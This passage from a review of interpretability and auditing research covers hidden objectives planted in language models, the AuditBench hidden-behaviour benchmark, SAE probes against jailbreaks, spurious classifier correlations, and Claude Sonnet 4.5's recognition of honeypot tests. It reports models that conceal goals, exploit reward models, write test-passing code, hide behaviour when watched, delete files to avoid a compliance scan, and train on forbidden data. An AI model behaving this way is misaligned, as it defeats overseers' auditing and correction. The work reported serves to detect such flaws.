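Only people who had both a warning and concept scores gave the defective model a median rating below the neutral 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't already know about the flaw. The medians support a slightly milder conclusion, because heat maps and concept scores raised some doubt even without a warning, lowering the defective model's rating from 4 to 3 while leaving the sound model's at 4.

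In an earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and other colleagues also asked people to spot defective models using heat maps. The participants mostly failed to spot them from the maps and relied on the models' predictions instead. The study also found that heat maps can expose a spurious background, but in that test the researchers knew which background to look for.

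In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Stephen Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in an image classifier, each of which causes a particular wrong answer. They gave 16 heat-map tools images that contained a trigger, and the tools often failed to highlight it. They also tested seven methods that don't need an example of the trigger, because they generate new images to show what a classifier responds to. Some of these methods helped people identify triggers, but none did so reliably.

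### A language model with a hidden objective

Language models can have flaws that are harder to pinpoint than a tag. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues planted one such flaw, a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited other flaws described in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

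Four teams who knew nothing about this objective looked for it. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

The successful teams inspected sparse autoencoder features, searched the training data, and used tricks to get the model to output the information it was trained to withhold. One trick is to have the model write the user's next message, because that training applies mainly to the model's own replies.

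The result is encouraging for targeted search, since the teams found a flaw they had no description of. It is weaker evidence for reading a network's internals, because the three successful teams also had the training data. In a later online discussion, Marks said that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, was a good baseline in the audit. Marks took this as evidence that people need interpretability for fewer tasks than expected. The study also had only four teams, too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

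### AuditBench

AI agents can repeat a search without remembering the answer, which human teams can't do. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used agents to search for 14 hidden behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. The behaviours include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

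Each behaviour appears in four versions. The researchers planted it with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The stricter method also penalised confessions directly.

The searcher was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made up to ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

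The three best tools were black-box. The first has the target continue a piece of plain text outside the chat format, the second has it write the user's message, and the third writes the opening words of the target's reply. Their success rates were 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. For each tool, another language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

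The benefit of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models that learned from conversations and had the same milder training, the tools made almost no difference. On models with the stricter training, they lowered success by three to four percentage points. Steering models towards honesty had the lowest success rate, 22.3% overall, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

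Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, but they helped in one case, where models criticised specific proposals to regulate AI. On one version of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features about AI governance and criticism of government. Two of the black-box tools reached 15 of 16 on the same version, so the white-box evidence was useful but not necessary.

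In another case, the agent failed to find the flaw despite having a relevant feature. The model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder produced a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for that kind of cheating. A stronger agent might have followed up on this feature, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that such gaps may narrow as agents improve.

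AuditBench measures detection much better than false alarms. Every target has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses don't lower the agent's score if the tenth is right. An agent that listed ten plausible flaws for every model could score fairly well and still be useless to a developer whose model has no flaws.

A low score can also reflect a weakly planted flaw. *AuditBench* reports that all 56 models show their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama does. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to 13 models from AuditBench's smaller set, which is based on Qwen3-14B. Only 7 of the 13 showed the behaviour in more than half of their answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model.

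### When the model explains itself

A white-box tool can appear to reveal something that we could have learned by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small language models. Each was trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a rule that uses one to four of the ten facts in the prompt. A third of the models also learned to state their true rule, a third to state a false one confidently, and a third learned no explanation.

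A language model then received ten of the target's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and proposed a rule to explain them. A second language model used that rule to predict 90 more decisions. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Information given | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the target's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
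| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the target explained itself truthfully, its explanation was the most useful information. When it gave no explanation or a false one, relevance patching did best. This method works backwards through the network from the answer to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributed. A simpler gradient-based method of the same type also helped. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, the main tools in attempts to explain large models, gave no reliable improvement.

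Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any white-box tool can add. Let $X$ be a new case, $Y$ the target's decision on it, $D$ the decisions already seen, $V$ the stated reason and $W$ the tool's output. With the best possible use of all the information, the gain in accuracy from adding $W$ is at most:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the examples and the stated reason do. If the stated reason fully determines every decision, $I$ is zero and the tool can't help. We therefore learn little about white-box methods from a test in which the model can disclose its flaw.

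The failures seem to come from what the tools measure. In one set of models, relevance patching scores depended mostly on whether a fact was part of the rule. Scores from the logit lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into words, depended more on which fact it was. The logit lens may therefore be detecting what the prompt is about instead of what the model does with it.

For a targeted search, naming the relevant facts may matter more than predicting every decision. Relevance patching had a larger lead over the ten decisions alone on a score that rewarded rules for including the right facts and penalised them for including wrong ones. The lead was 16.8 points when the target gave no explanation. The targets had only two billion parameters, though, and their rules were much tidier than most real behaviour.

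### Plain probes and sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results about sparse autoencoders. Their main test was detecting harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's refusals.

They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets with different jailbreaks. A plain probe can use every activation at a chosen layer, so it might rely on patterns that hold only in the training prompts. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few sparse autoencoder features to avoid these patterns and do better on the new prompts.

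The sparse autoencoder probes did worse than the plain probe, whose AUC was 1.0 on prompts like those in its training data and 0.999 on new kinds of prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 features did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

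Some of the loss comes from information the autoencoder leaves out. When Smith and colleagues trained a plain probe on activations rebuilt from the autoencoder's features, its AUC was 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on the new ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four leading sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data in which they had planted known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them.

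Marks objected that the probe experiment tests the wrong thing. Even a perfect list of a model's features might not produce probes that generalise better, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features. The DeepMind researchers answered that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so a large gap still counts against sparse autoencoders as practical tools. Both points seem right. The experiment shows that someone who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples should try a plain probe first, but it doesn't show that the features are wrong.

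Smith and colleagues did find one good use for the features. While inspecting the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they noticed one that detected question marks. All the questions in their data were harmless, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected the data before the final test, so the plain probe's excellent result partly depended on the sparse autoencoder.

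They suspect they could have found the problem in other ways. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious correlations using simple methods without sparse autoencoders and got similar results. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, accept that sparse autoencoders may be a poor way to act on known concepts but argue that they are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. The results for the AuditBench models that opposed AI regulation partly fit this view, since the features gave the agent an idea it rarely had from chat alone, although other tools gave it the same idea more often.

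### From a flag to a real flaw

A test that catches most flaws can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a team uses a sparse autoencoder to extract 10,000 features, of which 10 are flaws. An automatic test flags 90% of the flaws and 5% of the harmless features. It therefore flags 9 flaws and about 500 harmless features, so about 1.8% of the flagged features are flaws.

In general, if $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the share of candidates that are real flaws, the chance is:

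$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

If half the candidates in a benchmark were flawed ($p = 0.5$), 95% of the same test's flags would be correct. A benchmark can therefore make a method look far more trustworthy than it would be in a real search, even if both of the method's error rates stay the same.

If the team improved the test so that it flagged only 0.1% of harmless features, about 9 flags in 19 would be real. The team could instead confirm each flag with a second test, such as ablation. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, both tests would flag about 8 real flaws and 25 harmless features, and the chance that a flag is real would rise to 24%. The gain is smaller if both tests tend to make the same mistakes.

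### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. A flaw planted this way may leave a clearer trace than one that develops during ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting matters. They planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods to plant each quirk, adjusted so that the resulting models showed it about equally often.

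One of the search tools Szablewski and colleagues used was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right answer an average of 41.1% of the time on models trained directly to have a quirk, and 16.3% of the time on "student" models, which picked up the quirk by imitating the answers of a model from a different family.

In their closest attempt to imitate a natural flaw, they mixed the quirk into one of the model's normal training stages instead of adding it afterwards. The oracle's success rate on those models averaged 10.8%. The strongest results also generally depended on comparing the flawed model with a version that lacked the quirk, which developers often don't have for a real model. This suggests that standard tests overstate how easily white-box tools would find natural flaws, though the models were small and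 the quirks trivial.

Planted flaws can be harder to find than natural ones in other ways. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, whereas a natural flaw may show up in ordinary conversation because the model hasn't been trained to hide it. Training a model on unrelated data as well should make a planted flaw less conspicuous, but the effect was inconsistent. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, Szablewski and colleagues found that this extra training made the quirk substantially harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in four.

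Researchers could narrow the gap by checking that planting a flaw hasn't changed the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a model with a planted flaw should reliably show the planted behaviour and remain about as capable as the original. It notes that the paper on the hidden objective reported how often the model showed the behaviour, but not how well it could still chat in general or whether its activations still looked natural.

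Such checks wouldn't show whether success on planted flaws carries over to natural ones, which *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes as unclear. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on the same flaw planted in many different ways. In AuditBench, a change in training was enough to make the white-box tools hinder rather than help.

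## Spurious correlations found in trained classifiers

Classifiers also pick up flaws that nobody planted, usually because of how people collected the training data. Researchers have found such flaws in classifiers of photographs, X-rays and text, and have tried to remove some of them.

### Tags, markers and image borders

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a well-known case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They tested two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs for comparing such classifiers. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns in each area of the image. The two were about equally good at finding horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above the rest) of 81.6% and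 80.5%.

The researchers drew heat maps by dividing each classifier's score among the pixels of the image. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a copyright tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Heat maps can highlight a tag that a classifier does not use, so these edits are better evidence than the maps that the classifier relied on the tag.

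The neural network ignored the tag, but it recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that makes each image square, which for aeroplanes is mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected its answers. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only when software grouped similar maps together.

Neither flaw hurt the classifiers on the benchmark, because its test pictures had the same tags and blue skies. Lapuschkin and colleagues expected the Fisher vector classifier to miss horses in real-world pictures. The edited images support this but don't show how often the classifier would miss them.

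DeGrave, Janizek and Lee measured such a loss in COVID-19 classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Several teams had reported that year that their networks detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays, but many of the teams had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave and colleagues built a similar training set. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, many of them copied from scientific publications, and the negative ones from 112,120 NIH X-rays. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

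The resulting networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where both groups of patients came from one region, also did badly on the original images. Simpler models had the same problem. It also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

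Heat maps highlighted the edges of the image, the patient's shoulders, and the markers that label left and right. To test the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. They also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. None of these swaps had a larger effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. This is strong evidence that the network used the marker in these two images, but it doesn't show that the effect is usually so large.

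DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. Even the half that remained on images from Spain may partly depend on shortcuts, because some shortcuts work in both datasets. For example, patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both. Testing at a new hospital may therefore not reveal a spurious correlation that also holds there.

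One year into the pandemic, a review found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names such shortcuts as a major reason. More careful data collection may prevent some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals.

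### Searching a thousand classes

Checking heat maps one by one is slow, so *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin et al., 2022) introduced a faster way to screen all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The method searches for features that can trigger a label on their own, such as a bird feeder that makes a classifier label a photo "hummingbird" when there is no bird in it.

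A classifier's score for a class is a weighted sum of the activations in its second-to-last layer. Neuhaus and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which images of a class differ from each other, to rewrite the score of image $x$ for class $k$ as:

$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

Here $c_k$ is a constant and each $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of one component. For hummingbirds, one component tracked the feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the training images. The search had three steps:

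1. For each of the 128 components with the most variation, a program started from a plain grey image and altered it to increase that component's contribution.
2. The program kept the ten components whose generated images the classifier most confidently assigned to the class.
3. A person looked at each generated image, the five training images with the largest contribution, and heat maps for all six. The person marked the component as spurious if they consistently showed something other than the object.

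This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features across 233 classes remained.

To confirm that classifiers relied on these features, the researchers looked for real photographs that showed the feature without the object. They found photographs in which four different classifiers all labelled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The researchers had used only one of the four classifiers to find the features, so the fault probably lies in the training photographs.

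Accuracy on the ordinary test set doesn't reveal this problem, because few of its pictures show a feeder without a hummingbird. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore built a separate test with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. They scored each classifier by its average AUC for telling pictures of the object from pictures of the feature alone. One vision transformer scored 0.850 when trained only on ImageNet and 0.917 when first trained on a larger collection in which feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes, so more data reduced the problem but did not remove it. These scores don't measure how often a feeder would fool a classifier in everyday use, because the researchers kept only photographs that had fooled at least two of their four classifiers.

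Searches of this kind can miss features. An earlier search of ImageNet, which produced the Salient ImageNet dataset, used looser criteria and reported 630 spurious features, but missed the hummingbird feeder. Looking only at the images that activate a feature most can also mislead. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network to recognise shapes in images where squares appeared more often on the left. The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares and did not reveal that position mattered. Of six images with middling scores, three showed other shapes on the left.

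### A last layer that people can read

Another approach is to change the network so it is easier to inspect. Wong and colleagues replace the last layer with a sparse one, inspect the few features each class still uses, and test whether those features affect the answers.

For the first step, they kept the rest of the network fixed. If $x_i$ is the list of features the network computes for example $i$, and $y_i$ is the right answer, the new layer's weights $\beta$ and constant $\beta_0$ minimise:

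$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(x_i^\top\beta + \beta_0 - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Big]$$

This version is for predicting a number, and the one for predicting classes is similar. The first term measures error over the $N$ examples. The second penalises large weights, and its last part pushes many of them to exactly zero. Raising $\lambda$ makes the layer sparser. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough, compared with 2,048 in the original layer.

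The table shows accuracy in percent. In the last two columns, each layer uses only its most heavily weighted features, ten for images and five for text.

| Task | Original layer | Sparse layer | Original, top features only | Sparse, top features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 72.2 | 58.5 | 69.8 |
| Ten kinds of scene | 83.3 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 77.4 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 91.5 | 90.4 | 53.1 | 90.4 |
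| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 82.5 | 55.4 | 82.3 |
| Insulting comments | 72.7 | 77.1 | 50.0 | 75.8 |

Sparsity usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points, though it lowered it by about six for scenes and improved the detection of insults. In most cases, reading only the top features of the original layer would give a misleading idea of how it classifies inputs. On the text tasks, using those features alone was little better than guessing.

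The sparse layers also helped people predict what a classifier would do. Wong and colleagues showed online workers five features that an image classifier used for an unnamed class, then asked which of three pictures the classifier would score highest for that class. The workers were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% of the time with the original layer. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

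Developers had found that a classifier for toxic comments treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and had trained another version to avoid this. Wong and colleagues gave the corrected version a sparse layer and looked at the words that activated its features. Identity words no longer counted as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words shown for features that counted against it. To test this, the researchers added the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse classifier had caught, and it then labelled 74.4% of them as harmless.

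Replacing a network's last layer produces a different classifier, so a flaw found in the new one might not exist in the original. In this case, the corrected classifier also had the flaw with its original last layer, labelling 62.2% of the same altered comments as harmless.

For image classifiers, workers described a pattern that certain pictures shared, such as a chain-link fence in pictures of baseball players. Adding a fence to other pictures made the sparse classifier label them "ballplayer". Wong and colleagues could also correct more than 30% of its ImageNet errors by setting a single feature to zero for each picture. They had to know the correct label for each one, so the method helps explain errors but can't by itself prevent them.

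### Removing a feature

Once people have identified a spurious feature, they can try to remove it from the network. Neuhaus and colleagues did this by deleting the positive contributions of the set $S_k$ of spurious components from the score:

$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\}$$

On the test with feeders and similar features, this raised the score of the classifier used in the search from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. It helped stronger classifiers less. The score of one with 89.8% accuracy rose only from 0.919 to 0.925, with no loss of accuracy.

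Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, removed gender from a classifier meant to identify professions. They had trained it on short biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly, and the classifier mostly learned gender. In a test before the removal, on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, its answers matched the person's gender in 87.4% of cases and their profession in 61.9%.

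The classifier used the small language model Pythia-70M. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to estimate how much each feature affected the classifier's accuracy on its training data, and found 67 that mattered. They looked at the texts that activated each of these features, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession (for example, ones that promote female-associated words), and set those to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same data about male professors and female nurses.

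Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the percentage of professions each classifier identified correctly, first overall and then in the one of the four groups where it did worst.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
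| Before removal | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| After removal | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0 / 91.9 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

After retraining, the repaired classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced data, even though their own training data included no female professors or male nurses. In the small model, removing features produced most of the improvement without retraining. In the larger ones, this brought the match between predictions and gender close to chance, but overall accuracy rose only slightly until the classifier was retrained on the remaining features.

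In the largest model, a simpler method, a probe restricted to a few autoencoder features, reached 95.0%, compared with 96.0% for removal and retraining. Yin and colleagues also found the features faster by fitting a sparse regression to recorded activations. On Gemma-2-9B this took 107 seconds instead of 908, not counting the time people spent interpreting the features, and accuracy after retraining was 96.9%.

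Sparse autoencoders did matter in the original experiment. Marks and colleagues tried their method on individual neurons but could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to ablate, accuracy reached only 75.5%. Their method doesn't require naming the unwanted feature in advance, but in this test they knew it was gender because they had chosen the training data. Someone without that knowledge might have judged the 67 features differently.

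### When a correlation counts as spurious

In that experiment's training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The labels fitted gender and profession equally well, so they could not be used to tell which feature was unwanted. Gender was spurious only because the classifier was meant to predict profession.

A feature's meaning can be ambiguous in the same way. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would suggest a bias, or "male", which would be a proper reason for the choice. Only testing the model on sentences unlike its training texts could show which it represents.

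In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reports that machine learning researchers use the word differently. Bell and Wang note that bright nights go with large tides because both depend on the moon. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and could help predict the tides. Very few of the 65 papers they reviewed relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would not hold for new data, was not something a person would use, or was socially harmful.

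These four standards can conflict, for example over whether a classifier should use an animal's habitat to identify it. Classifiers often learn to tell cows from camels partly by whether the background is grass or desert. A person trying to identify a blurry animal far away would sensibly take the habitat into account too, even though grass is not part of a cow and so seems irrelevant to the task.

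Whether a correlation holds for new data depends on where people use the classifier. Suppose 90% of the cow pictures and 10% of the camel pictures used for training show grass. Seeing grass then makes the odds of a cow nine times higher, which helps classify similar pictures. In a zoo that keeps both animals on grass, the grass doesn't help tell them apart, and a classifier that still multiplies the odds by nine will mistake some camels for cows.

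The 2024 survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* defines a spurious attribute as one that is associated with the label but doesn't predict it. In the training data the attribute does predict the label, so even this formal definition makes sense only if someone specifies the conditions under which the attribute stops predicting it.

Neuhaus and colleagues accept that spurious features are difficult to define properly and that people also use context. They avoid much of the dispute by looking only for features that trigger the answer on their own. "Koala" is the wrong answer for a picture of eucalyptus leaves with no koala, even if habitat is a reasonable clue. Their criterion does not settle whether the leaves should make a classifier more confident when there is also a grey shape in the tree.

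Medical cases can be disputed too. DeGrave and colleagues point out that if COVID-19 is more common in one sex, a network could use the patient's sex to help predict the disease. A hospital that wants the most accurate prediction may welcome this, but a radiologist who wants to know what the lungs show would not.

### What removal can cost

Removing a feature known to be spurious can still make a classifier less accurate. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves that this can happen in linear models even when the legitimate features fully determine the right answer.

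The simplest example has two legitimate features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the right answer is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$. The spurious feature is $s = z_1 + a z_2$, where $a$ is a constant. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit this training example, and training selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and ignores $z_2$, so it predicts $2z_1$. With $s$, it can use smaller weights, 1 for $z_1$ and 1 for $s$, and predict $z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + a z_2$. If $a$ is 2, this prediction is always right, and removing $s$ introduces errors. If $a$ is −2, the model's errors are twice as large with $s$ as without it, so removing $s$ helps. The spurious feature carries information about $z_2$, which the training data never covered, and this information can be helpful or misleading.

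Removing a spurious feature can therefore help some groups and harm others, depending on which features vary most within each group. Removal isn't guaranteed to help even when the training data is balanced so that the spurious feature is unrelated to the right answer.

Khani and Liang found similar effects in neural networks, using tasks such as detecting toxic comments without relying on identity terms and detecting lipstick in photographs of celebrities without relying on earrings. Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy, but the effect varied by group, from a gain of 30% to a loss of 7%. In the celebrity photographs, removing hair colour also made the network more sensitive to earrings.

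A weak spurious correlation can help a network learn. When O'Mahony and colleagues trained their shape classifier on data where shape was weakly correlated with position, it did better on a test where position gave no clue to shape than when it was trained with no correlation. A strong correlation brought its accuracy down towards chance. They suggest that the extra signal from position may have made training easier, but they did not establish the cause.

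Neuhaus and colleagues attribute several of the new errors in their repaired classifier to test pictures in which the object, such as a hockey puck, is often not visible. The original classifier could get such pictures right only from the surroundings, so some of the lost accuracy may not have come from recognizing the object.

Khani and Liang avoided the loss of average accuracy by also training on unlabelled examples. The resulting networks were about as accurate on average as those that used the spurious feature, and changing that feature no longer affected their answers.

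## Harmful features found in language models

Harmful features in a language model are harder to catch than spurious features in an image classifier, whose wrong labels people can check against the images. The behaviour a harmful feature causes may appear only in untested situations, or may disappear when someone tests for it. Investigators have usually started from an odd-looking result and searched for its cause.

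### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested the model for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that conflict with what its developers intend. One test set had 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. In one, an AI assistant has been sharing its company's techniques with students, and a compliance scan is about to expose this. A maintenance window would let the assistant delete the files without leaving a record.

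Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers investigated whether the model's good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing misaligned in any of 100 scenarios, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the final version of a language model with an earlier version from post-training, the stage in which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text. Several of the ten features whose activity rose most on the misalignment tests were features for fake or fictional content.

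The researchers then repeated the tests while subtracting one of 14 directions from the model's activations. Ten were autoencoder features. The other four were computed without an autoencoder, by taking the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real.

| Test set | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering |
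|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a check, the researchers ran the honeypots while subtracting ten random autoencoder features at the same strength. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but did nothing misaligned, so disturbing the model in just any direction doesn't produce the effect.

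The experiment doesn't show that the tests had hidden a true misbehaviour rate of 8% or 9%. That figure is the highest result from 14 directions, most of which gave 5% or less, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to make its effects as visible as possible. Steering can also put a model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. In the scenario about the students, the steered model deleted the files without writing any reasoning about it. Anthropic notes that this is unusual for unsteered misbehaviour and may mean that the steering had weakened the model's reasoning.

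A direction might also combine recognition of tests with something closer to ethical caution. If so, subtracting it would weaken both. Anthropic considers such a combination unlikely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out.

The evidence more strongly supports the modest conclusion that recognising tests explains some of the improvement over earlier models. Even with the most effective direction subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than Sonnet 4. The gap was large on the research tests, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of cases. The earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same steering and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Later training therefore improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

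The researchers also tried steering in 50 longer audits, in which another AI model invents a situation and plays it out with the target. When they subtracted a feature for "fake or suspicious content", Sonnet 4.5 trained a model on user data marked "Do Not Use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules. It generally became more willing to follow harmful instructions, but it didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

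This question would have been hard to answer from outputs alone. Researchers could have discarded every run in which the model mentioned a test, but that would leave the runs in which it recognised the test without mentioning it. They could also have made the scenarios more realistic, and the audit doesn't show which approach would have revealed more. The audit does suggest that the internal method can be simple. At least two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour in the longer audits. One of them was the contrast between a fictional and a real scenario, which takes two sentences to produce.

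### When narrow training spreads

Sometimes developers introduce a harmful feature by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. On a selection of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples requested insecure code for a class on security, so learning to write insecure code was not enough to cause it.

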